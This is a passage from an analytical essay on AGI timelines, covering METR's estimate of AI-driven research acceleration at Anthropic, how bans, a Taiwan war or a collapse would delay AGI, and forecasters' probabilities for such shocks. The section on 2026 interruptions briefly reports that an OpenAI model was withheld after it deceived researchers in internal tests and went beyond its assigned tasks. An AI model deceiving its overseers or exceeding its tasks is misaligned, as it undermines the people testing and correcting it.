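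### Anthropic's acceleration

That evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, its training compute and its staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic has been improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

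METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up its model improvement is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI ability. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the estimate overstates the speed-up since then.

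METR credits AI with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also found nothing obvious that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks too. Readers therefore can't check METR's judgment on the two points that matter most for a forecast, which are how much AI is contributing and whether progress will keep speeding up.

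#### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows when companies use more chips and when software improves. Growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, so software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

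Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute hasn't grown faster than before, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because ideas are also getting harder to find, she estimates that it would take around 10 times as much labour today. Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

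Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent among 130 research staff surveyed in March 2026 thought AI let them produce about four times as much. They were judging their own output, with no comparison group, and surveys like that can be badly wrong. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those who had the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large difference, but it comes from a single task with a clear target, and the experiment didn't measure whether AI helps people choose which problem to work on.

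#### Whether extra chips did part of the work

Cotra's figures are also relevant to the production function. With no unusual growth in experiment compute, speeding up software research 2.5-fold requires about 6 times the labour if *p* is close to zero, 8 times if it is −0.25 and 14 times if it is −0.5. If *p* is −1, a 2.5-fold speed-up is impossible, because adding labour can at most double the speed of research.

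Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2025 model, drew a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He argues that extra labour alone has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, and that this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He still thinks a shortage of experiment compute could slow progress later. He therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow.

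His argument requires that Anthropic's experiment compute didn't also jump. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but that is a different use of chips. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has good reason to give them more computing power, and that this would cut AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, if experiment compute grows in step with labour, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI's work and 36% to the extra chips.

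This greatly changes what the evidence shows about *p*. If experiment compute had doubled relative to its old trend, a 2.5-fold speed-up would need only 3.3 times the labour even with *p* at −1, so the strong bottleneck that Davidson rules out would be possible again.

Tadepalli infers the extra experiment compute from what a sensible company would do, but chips were scarce and expensive in 2026. Anthropic rented much more computing power that year, but it also had many more customers to serve. One could also fairly credit AI with the whole 80%, since the extra experiments would have been pointless without AI to design and run them. For forecasters, the important point is that, if Tadepalli is right, AI researchers are still limited by the chip shortage and have made each company want more chips.

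#### A late benefit from reasoning models

Another explanation gives AI's own research a much smaller role. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed once before, in the second half of 2024. OpenAI was then starting to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI wasn't yet good enough to do much research, so nobody credited it with the change. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning training later.

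Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other companies. That also fits, because part of Anthropic's gain would then be catching up with them.

METR's report is compatible with this account of how the acceleration started, but differs on why it has continued, and METR's reasons for that are secret. A single improvement in training should change the pace once and then leave it steady, whereas the pace should keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research. The first half of 2027 ought to show which explanation is better. For now, METR's access to internal data is a good reason to attribute most of the present pace to AI, but not to treat the 80% figure as precise.

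#### A surprise to the forecasters

The size of the effect surprised people who had expected AI to speed up research. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In August the AI Futures Project judged that progress was going 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8), five months ahead of the scenario. Their August forecasts had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance.

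One of their August methods shows how far off they were. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. At that rate, a tenfold speed-up would arrive around December 2027, and the twentyfold speed-up he associated with full coding automation would follow in May 2028. But Cotra estimated that the speed-up for all research labour at Anthropic, of which coding is only a part, was already about tenfold in November 2026.

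Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate what this means for when AI will make human AI researchers redundant. Extrapolating the rise in automation that Anthropic reports gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations from their full model that match METR's estimate, they got an earlier date than either. When they also required a speed-up of just 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. The team published quickly and says some of the modelling may contain errors.

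These methods are less independent than they appear, because most start from METR's report or from surveys of Anthropic's staff. If the current speed-up comes partly from reasoning training, several of them will give dates that are too early for the same reason. The failure of the August forecasts is still informative. Those models already included AI research automation, and the people who built them were among the forecasters who expected the most from it. A forecaster who expected less should presumably make a larger revision.

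#### Google DeepMind's report

Google DeepMind's experience appears to have been different. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organization.

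Then in late November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true. AI might do a large share of the work but only offset the growing difficulty of research, so that progress continues at its old rate instead of slowing. Or the help may have grown within weeks. But an executive's praise for his company's products in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and his remark includes no estimate of the size of the effect.

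DeepMind's result is evidence against the idea that any company with good coding AI automatically doubles its pace. It matters less for forecasting when the first AGI will arrive, because that date depends on the fastest company. If Anthropic keeps working at twice its old speed, a competitor's failure to do the same won't change that date much.

### Baseline, boost or both

AI speeds up research through companies' ordinary work, so the forecaster should count the effect in her baseline and not again as a boost. If she based her six years on the pace of progress before October 2025, and the leading company keeps up twice that pace, the six years become three. At 1.4 times the pace, they become about four years and three months, and if AI's help only offsets research getting harder, they stay at six. She should also allow for the pace to rise further or fade. She could reasonably move her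 baseline to around four years and put more probability on dates before 2029.

She might still add a boost for a government programme, and software affects what that could achieve in two opposite ways.

AI labour makes extra chips more useful. If *p* is −1 and a project gets 6.7 times as many chips, divided between training and experiments as before, the extra experiment compute makes research only about 1.7 times as productive with today's labour. If AI has already multiplied labour by ten, the same extra compute makes research 4.4 times as productive, because many more ideas are waiting to be tested. Counting the larger training runs as well, pooling the chips gains about 15 months of progress at the old pace without the extra labour and 20 months with it. Where the gain falls within the earlier range of eleven months to two years therefore depends on how much AI labour there is.

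But if the baseline pace has doubled, those 20 months of normal progress would have taken only ten months without the project. The project therefore saves less time, even though it makes a bigger leap.

Better software also moves the physical limit closer. It makes AGI more likely to be possible on chips that already exist, so an earliest date about 15 months away becomes more plausible than one three years away. A boost could save at most three years with the old baseline of six years and limit of three, but it can save at most 21 months with a baseline of three years and a limit of 15 months. Faster software therefore makes leaving out boosts a smaller mistake for this forecaster, provided she has moved her baseline.

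Some of the remaining delay comes from learning on the job, which doesn't depend on software or factories. The definition of AGI requires it to do nearly all cognitive work, including jobs that people learn by experience. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. He thinks it could take from six months to twenty years to reach senior level, depending on the profession, because some lessons come from events that happen only once a decade. Many copies could pool what they learn, but they couldn't learn from events that hadn't happened yet. A forecaster who takes this part of the definition literally should accept a longer minimum time to AGI than one who counts AI as AGI once it can learn any job.

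The consequences are much larger for somebody with a late baseline. Suppose her forecast gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, and leaves out a software intelligence explosion. She then adds a 25% chance of an explosion that produces AGI by the early 2030s. Her median moves seven years earlier, to around 2043, the date by which her old forecast gave a one in three chance. To reject this change, she has to argue that *r* is below 1 or that experiments will hold AI researchers back. She can't object that factories take years to build, because a software intelligence explosion is by definition acceleration that doesn't need more chips.

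## Whether a ban, a war or a collapse could delay AGI without limit

A ban, a war or an economic collapse has no maximum length, so any of them could in principle delay AGI for a century. But research usually continues somewhere during such interruptions, and people usually have strong reasons to end them. A delay of many decades would require progress to stop almost completely and people to be unable or unwilling to restart it.

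### Why a ten-year ban isn't a ten-year delay

Suppose AGI is six years away when governments impose a ban that lasts ten years. Research continues at 40% of its normal pace, perhaps in exempt projects or in countries that haven't joined the ban. The world makes four years' worth of progress during the ban, so two years' worth remain when it ends. AGI arrives after twelve years instead of six, so the ten-year ban delays it by only six years.

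In general, if a fraction *f* of normal progress continues during an interruption of *L* years, the delay is *L*(1 − *f*) years. This formula holds only if AGI doesn't arrive before the interruption ends. If AGI had been three years away when the ban began, it would have arrived seven and a half years into the ban, four and a half years late.

Even a permanent ban causes only a finite delay if some work continues despite it. At 40% of the normal pace, work that would have taken six years takes 15, so the ban delays AGI by nine years. At 10% of the normal pace, the same work takes 60 years, a delay of 54.

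Progress may also be faster than normal after a ban, because researchers have unused ideas or more chips than before. If it is twice as fast, the last two years of work take one year, and the ten-year ban delays AGI by five years instead of six. Catch-up can't save more time than the remaining work would have taken at the normal pace, and the same limit applies to a boost.

How long the interruption itself lasts depends on its hazard rate, here the chance per year that it ends. A ban with a 20% chance of ending each year has no maximum length, but it lasts five years on average and has only about a 1% chance of lasting more than twenty.

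Very long bans are much more common if a ban becomes less likely to end the longer it lasts. Suppose half of the bans that last one year go on to last two, half of those last four, and so on. Then one in 128 of the one-year bans lasts at least 128 years, and the average length is infinite. An AI ban could become either more or less likely to end as it ages, because laws and habits might entrench it, but better software might make it easier to break.

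### The interruptions of 2026

No government has stopped AI development, but the US government and OpenAI both held back finished models in 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone. Later that month the government let more than a hundred American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and full access returned on July 1, after 19 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a return to the situation before the order.

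In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and went beyond the tasks they gave it. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new version.

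These interruptions probably delayed AGI by very little. Anthropic's order could have slowed research because it covered foreign staff, but METR found that the company's progress roughly doubled in speed over a period that includes those 19 days. Release delays don't accumulate the way research delays do. If a government holds every new model for 30 days before release while the company works on the next one, the public gets AGI 30 days late, however many models come before it.

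A forecaster can also learn little about a treaty from these interruptions. Each one affected a single company's products, and the company lost sales while it lasted. The government wanted assurances that Anthropic could give within weeks. A treaty would have to stop the training of new models in many countries, and it would end when governments thought the danger had passed or when one of them broke it. Neither depends much on how quickly a company can fix a product. The June order does show how suddenly an interruption can begin, because the government used export powers it already had.

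### How long halts have lasted in other fields

Halts in other fields are closer to an AI ban, because they stopped experiments rather than the sale of finished products.

| Halt | What stopped | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar moratorium, 1974–75 | Some experiments that combine DNA from different organisms | About 7 months | Scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California |
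| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | American, British and Soviet test explosions | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | New federal funding for work that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | 38 months | The government introduced a review process |
| Restraint on human cloning, since 1997 | Attempts to produce a cloned baby | Almost 30 years | It hasn't ended |

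Four cases are too few for a reliable average, and a different selection could make halts look longer or shorter. How the halts ended is more informative. The Asilomar moratorium and the gain-of-function pause were temporary by design, and research resumed once there were rules for doing it more safely. An AI pause could end this way if researchers found a convincing method for making advanced AI safe, though nobody knows how long that would take.

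The nuclear test moratorium ended because the Soviet Union decided it would gain by testing. A halt can also delay a technology by less time than the halt lasts, because other work continues. Weapons laboratories kept designing bombs during the moratorium, and within two months of resuming tests, the Soviet Union set off the most powerful bomb ever tested. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb while it was in effect, in February 1960.

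Human cloning is the best evidence that restraint can last. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and many countries then banned cloning babies. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone since, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. A rogue clinic would need far less equipment than a rogue AI company. But hardly anybody wants a cloned baby enough to risk a dead or disabled child, and a country that allows cloning gains no military or economic advantage from it. AGI would offer enormous military and economic advantages, so an AI ban would face pressures more like those that ended the test moratorium.

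### What an AI ban would have to stop

A ban in one country would probably delay AGI least. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but other countries didn't, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

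The delay to AGI could be longer than those catch-up times. A developer that reached the old frontier would still have to go beyond it, probably with fewer chips. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo also argued that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too.

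Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore propose a worldwide agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to move them to a monitored building. Large AI data centres are hard to hide and few companies make the chips, so the agreement would be much more practical to enforce than a ban on ordinary software.

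#### Better software makes a ban easier to break

Limits on chips become weaker as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold a year. Suppose that when the ban begins, training AGI would take 100,000 chips. If software kept improving at that rate, 16 chips would be enough after eight years:

ln(100,000 / 16) / ln 3 ≈ 8 years

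A violator could then train AGI on equipment that inspectors don't look for. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

So the agreement would restrict research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed software progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, the same reduction to 16 chips would take 33 years. These rough figures may understate how long a chip limit works, since some of the best software improvements help only in very large training runs. But they show that how long a ban works depends more on how well governments control research than on how many chips they find.

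Controlling research is harder than finding data centres. Scher and colleagues think governments could do it by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Their plan relies on stopping the research before AI can do much of it. They acknowledge that after that point, governments would also have to control how people run existing models. Given how much AI seems to have sped up Anthropic's research by late 2026, that point may be close or already past.

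#### What happens when a ban breaks

A country could cheat on a ban in secret or withdraw from it. Inspections help against cheating but not against withdrawal, and a country that withdraws with its data centres intact can start a large training run almost immediately. Scher and colleagues compare an agreement that leaves data centres intact with a stricter one that dismantles AI chips and the industry that makes them. After the stricter ban, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, and others could pressure or attack it during that time. The stricter ban would therefore still delay AGI for years after it collapsed.

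Scher and colleagues' own proposal keeps the chips and has no end date. Governments would lift the restrictions when, for example, researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Scher and colleagues say this could take decades, but they concede that an agreement might not last that long.

### A slowdown that still allows AGI

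In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a different proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Plan A's ten-year delay applies to superintelligence, not to AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the countries let AI improve under joint supervision until the mid-2030s, when it is about as able as the best human experts, then pause and use it to work on alignment. If there is no deal in the scenario, AI reaches that level only two months before superintelligence, according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Both would then arrive around 2030, so Plan A delays AGI by roughly five years.

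The plan doesn't stop AI altogether, partly because its authors think even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about thirty years, but the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two. The authors also expect that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using those chips could reach a dangerous level after somewhat more than a decade. Such a project would be short of chips for both its experiments and its final training run.

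Kokotajlo badly wants AI to slow down, which makes his team's doubts about a long halt more credible. But the team is arguing for Plan A over a halt, so it has a reason to stress how fragile a halt would be.

#### Faster progress after the deal ends

Under Plan A, chip factories keep working while governments restrict software. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks (5² = 25 times as fast). If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day.

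Such fast progress would be very dangerous, but it would hardly change the date. Suppose superintelligence is one year away when the deal begins, and the deal breaks down after three years with none of that year's work done. The work then takes two weeks, so superintelligence arrives about two years late instead of three. If the deal lasts ten years, superintelligence arrives about nine years late instead of ten. Faster work can save at most the one year that remained, however many chips have piled up.

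The AI Futures Project wants to prevent this catch-up by having the United States and China destroy the new data centres if the deal ends. Each country would put its data centres where the other could easily attack them. Forethought doubts that governments would go through with it, because they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots that by then made up most of the economy. It leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, which would leave less computing power available to anyone who broke the deal.

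*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that a short, badly planned pause can also use up the political will for pausing without making anyone safer. One failed ban might therefore make a second, longer one less likely.

### A war that stops Taiwan's chips

A war over Taiwan would stop most new chips from arriving but leave the existing ones running, most of them in the United States. If Taiwan made 90% of the world's AI chips and an invasion at the start of 2027 stopped all of that production, the remaining 10% would add about 9% to the world's AI computing power in a year. By comparison, that computing power grew about 2.6-fold in the past year.

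The loss could be even greater at first, because the AI processors TSMC was making in Arizona in 2025 still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. A regional war could also disrupt factories or shipping in South Korea, which produces most high-bandwidth memory. The loss should be smaller later in the decade, since TSMC said in 2025 that it would eventually have about 30% of its most advanced production in Arizona.

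A replacement factory takes three to five years to build and bring to full output. The companies that make chipmaking equipment are mainly in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, so they would probably survive. But TSMC's most experienced engineers are in Taiwan, and every government would want the same machines and workers at once. Four years is therefore an optimistic estimate for restoring pre-war output.

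The delay to AGI depends on how much software improves during those four years. In the earlier example, software efficiency tripled each year and effective compute grew 7.5-fold, so software supplied about 55% of progress (ln 3 / ln 7.5). If software kept improving at that pace without new chips, a four-year gap would delay AGI by 1.8 years. If software stalled along with the chips, the delay would be about four years. A forecaster with a baseline of late 2032 should expect AGI between late 2034 and late 2036.

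The shortage might barely affect the leading company at first. If it had 15% of the world's AI computing power, it could keep increasing its computing power 2.5-fold a year for two years by buying or renting other companies' chips.

#### The compute slowdown paper

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect the longer delay. They study METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete with a given reliability. They use two equations:

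Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is software efficiency, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. In the second equation, the growth of *A* depends on *E*, the experiment compute. When β is positive, ideas get harder to find as software improves.

If experiment compute grows at a constant rate, software efficiency eventually grows at a rate proportional to it. Time horizons and computing power both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that, under their equations, the growth rate of the time horizon must then be proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

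They checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size, but developers trained them with nearly the same methods, so software efficiency is roughly constant within a family. The equations imply that the time horizon should rise with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for the balance between model size and training data, which differs between smaller and larger models.

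The fit is good, but it comes from only two model families, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. The test measures how ability depends on training compute when software stays the same. It doesn't test the assumption that matters most for a war, which is that software stops improving when experiment compute stops growing. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only input to software research, and they acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion.

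They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which its computing power grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the work remains when growth slows. If the speed of progress halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 slips by one year and a milestone due in 2034 slips by six. The delays also grow if extra computing power brings diminishing returns. In a version that includes diminishing returns, the milestone for one-week tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

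When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of computing power slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not add AI researchers, whose number can grow much faster than a company's staff.

The paper's dates are outdated because it assumes that time horizons double every seven months, while METR's figure since 2023 is 131 days. AI will therefore be closer to the paper's milestones before any slowdown in 2028, so by the paper's own logic the delays should be shorter. Anthropic's progress in 2026 is also evidence that AI labour can speed up research when training compute grows no faster than usual. Software progress would probably slow during a chip shortage but not stop, so a four-year gap would cause a delay of two to four years.

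The paper describes slower growth rather than a complete halt, so it is an imperfect guide to the effects of a war. Still, none of these calculations gives a delay close to decades. To push AGI from 2032 to 2050, a war would have to keep chip production down long after other countries could have built new factories. Governments at war would badly want chips for weapons and intelligence, and would pay almost anything to replace them.

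### A collapse that lasts decades

A financial crash alone probably wouldn't cause such a long delay either. Investors would stop paying for new data centres, but the old ones would still work, and a bankrupt company's chips would go to somebody else at a low price. After the dot-com crash of 2000, similarly, internet companies used fibre-optic cables that failed companies had laid. If a crash halved the speed of progress for three years, AGI would come a year and a half late.

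Economies can take many years to recover from a depression. American output took about seven years to return to its 1929 level. Russia's economy shrank by roughly 40% in the 1990s and took until about 2007 to regain its 1990 size. AI progress might slow more than the rest of the economy, because sustaining today's pace requires spending to keep rising, not just to recover. But a depression in one country would leave others free to continue developing AI, and even a worldwide one would leave factories, engineers and published research in place.

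A delay of decades becomes likely only if the world loses the ability to make advanced chips and can't quickly rebuild it. A large nuclear war or an extremely deadly pandemic could cause this by killing specialists and breaking up the trade that chipmakers depend on. No country makes all the machines, chemicals and parts that an advanced chip factory needs, so a factory that survived would still have to stop if enough suppliers disappeared. The chips already installed would gradually fail, and survivors would need electricity for hospitals and food more urgently than for AI.

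The speed of recovery would then matter more than the initial damage. Suppose a disaster cuts chip production to 1% of its former level. If production then grows 2.5-fold each year, it recovers in five years. If it grows 20% a year, which would be fast for a ruined economy, it takes 25 years, and AGI might still need more chips than the world had before the disaster.

Surviving knowledge would shorten the delay after a disaster. Copies of research papers, programs and trained models would probably survive in many countries. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than creating one, so engineers rebuilding the industry could use AI from before the disaster to help them. They would also know that AI at that level was possible and roughly how to build it, which nobody knew the first time. The delay would be endless only if the world never regained the means to build AGI, or if every country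 that regained them refused to use them.

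## How likely each kind of shock is, and how shocks affect one another

On current estimates, delaying shocks are about as likely as accelerating ones. The argument for forecasting later dates assumes they are at least as likely. The middle estimates below imply a 39% chance of at least one of three delaying shocks in the next six years: a Taiwan war, an international AI halt or a depression. A 2025 workshop estimated a 34% chance that a US government project will build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Several of these numbers come from a handful of people, and some of the most important events have no good estimate.

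### War over Taiwan

The Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) drew the most forecasters, 886. In November 2025 they gave a 10% chance of a full-scale invasion before 2028. On a companion question about a full blockade, 90 forecasters gave a 40% chance of one before 2030 and 70% before 2035. A blockade could stop chip exports without an invasion, so it may matter more for AI forecasts.

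Bettors on Polymarket put the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan by the end of 2027 at 13% on July 29, 2026, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. But the bet pays out if China tries to take any inhabited Taiwanese territory, including Kinmen, a group of islands just off the Chinese coast that makes no advanced chips. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack the main island in the six months from November 25, 2025.

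The risk also changes from year to year. American officials now doubt China will invade Taiwan before 2028, according to *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, October 2026). Purges have delayed the Chinese military's preparations, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expect the danger to rise after the election if the present ruling party wins again.

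The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed 447 experts in late 2025, and 70% of them thought China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% two years before. A forecast can't use that figure as a 70% probability, because it is the share of experts who agreed with a statement. The result would be the same if each expert who agreed thought an attempt was 55% likely.

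### Halts, laws and recessions

The only prediction markets on an international halt have few traders. *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AI development*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, stood at 23% in March 2026, with about nine traders. It resolves yes if there is an enforced limit on training the most advanced AI by the end of 2033. Either the United States, China, the EU and the UK must all adopt the limit, or a smaller coalition must commit to enforcing it against everyone else.

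Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* has a question about a less drastic step than a worldwide halt, whether the United States and China will both join a treaty that controls or merely monitors AI development. In August 2025, 22 forecasters gave that 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. A worldwide halt should be less likely than such a treaty, yet Manifold's traders gave the halt at least as high a probability. An older Manifold page, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, listed a related market in February 2025 that gave 5% to an international pause being in effect on January 1, 2028. A yearly chance of 2–3% fits these forecasts about as well as any other figure.

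The nearest substitute for a forecast of a US law that could block frontier models is a survey question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The order against Anthropic came days after the survey closed and didn't count because the models were already out. Blocking a release barely delays AGI if research continues, and there appears to be no comparable forecast for a law that stops training.

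There is no good estimate for a severe recession either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a depression risk of 0.5% a year, a rough historical rate. Ordinary recessions are far more common (the United States has had about a dozen since 1945), but AI progress continued through the last few. The relevant risk is a years-long collapse in AI investment, which could happen without a general depression, so 0.5% may well be too low.

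### A state-led project

Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to suppose that, by 2035, an American developer builds the first AI that makes research on AI methods ten times as fast. On average, the respondents gave a 34% chance that the US government would lead the project, with an average 90% interval of 11–61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The respondents thought the most likely form of government leadership was a government-led consortium of companies, at 14%, and gave outright nationalization a 4% chance.

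The participants also saw data on 35 earlier American technologies. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of past AI developments, so this history supports almost any answer, depending on which earlier technologies AGI resembles. Almost none of the participants changed their minds during three hours of discussion.

Metaculus forecasters give an even lower chance, 11%, that a government project produces the first AGI, even though they expect such a project to launch in 2028. In December 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* was May 2028, only three months later than the current median. But forecasters then also gave a one in four chance that the launch would come after 2038 or not at all.

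Forecasters give much higher probabilities to much smaller projects. In April 2026, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project*, a market with about seven traders, put the chance of such a project by 2030 at 77%. Any single government project worth $10 billion qualifies. Companies are spending nearly a hundred times that each year on AI chips and data centres, so a project could qualify without making AGI arrive noticeably sooner.

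The table converts these estimates into yearly rates, as if the risk were the same every year.

| Event | Chance | Date of estimate | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China attacks any inhabited Taiwanese territory by end of 2027 | 13% | July 2026 | 9% |
| Full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2028 | 10% | November 2025 | 5% |
| Full blockade of Taiwan before 2035 | 70% | November 2025 | 12% |
| Attack on or blockade of Taiwan's main island within six months | 1% | November 2025 | 2% |
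| Enforced international moratorium by end of 2033 | 23% | March 2026 | 3% |
| International pause in effect on January 1, 2028 | 5% | February 2025 | 2% |
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI release by 2030 | 50% | May–June 2026 | about 15% |
| US or Chinese AI project of $10 billion or more by 2030 | 77% | April 2026 | 27% |

### A short wait leaves less time for shocks

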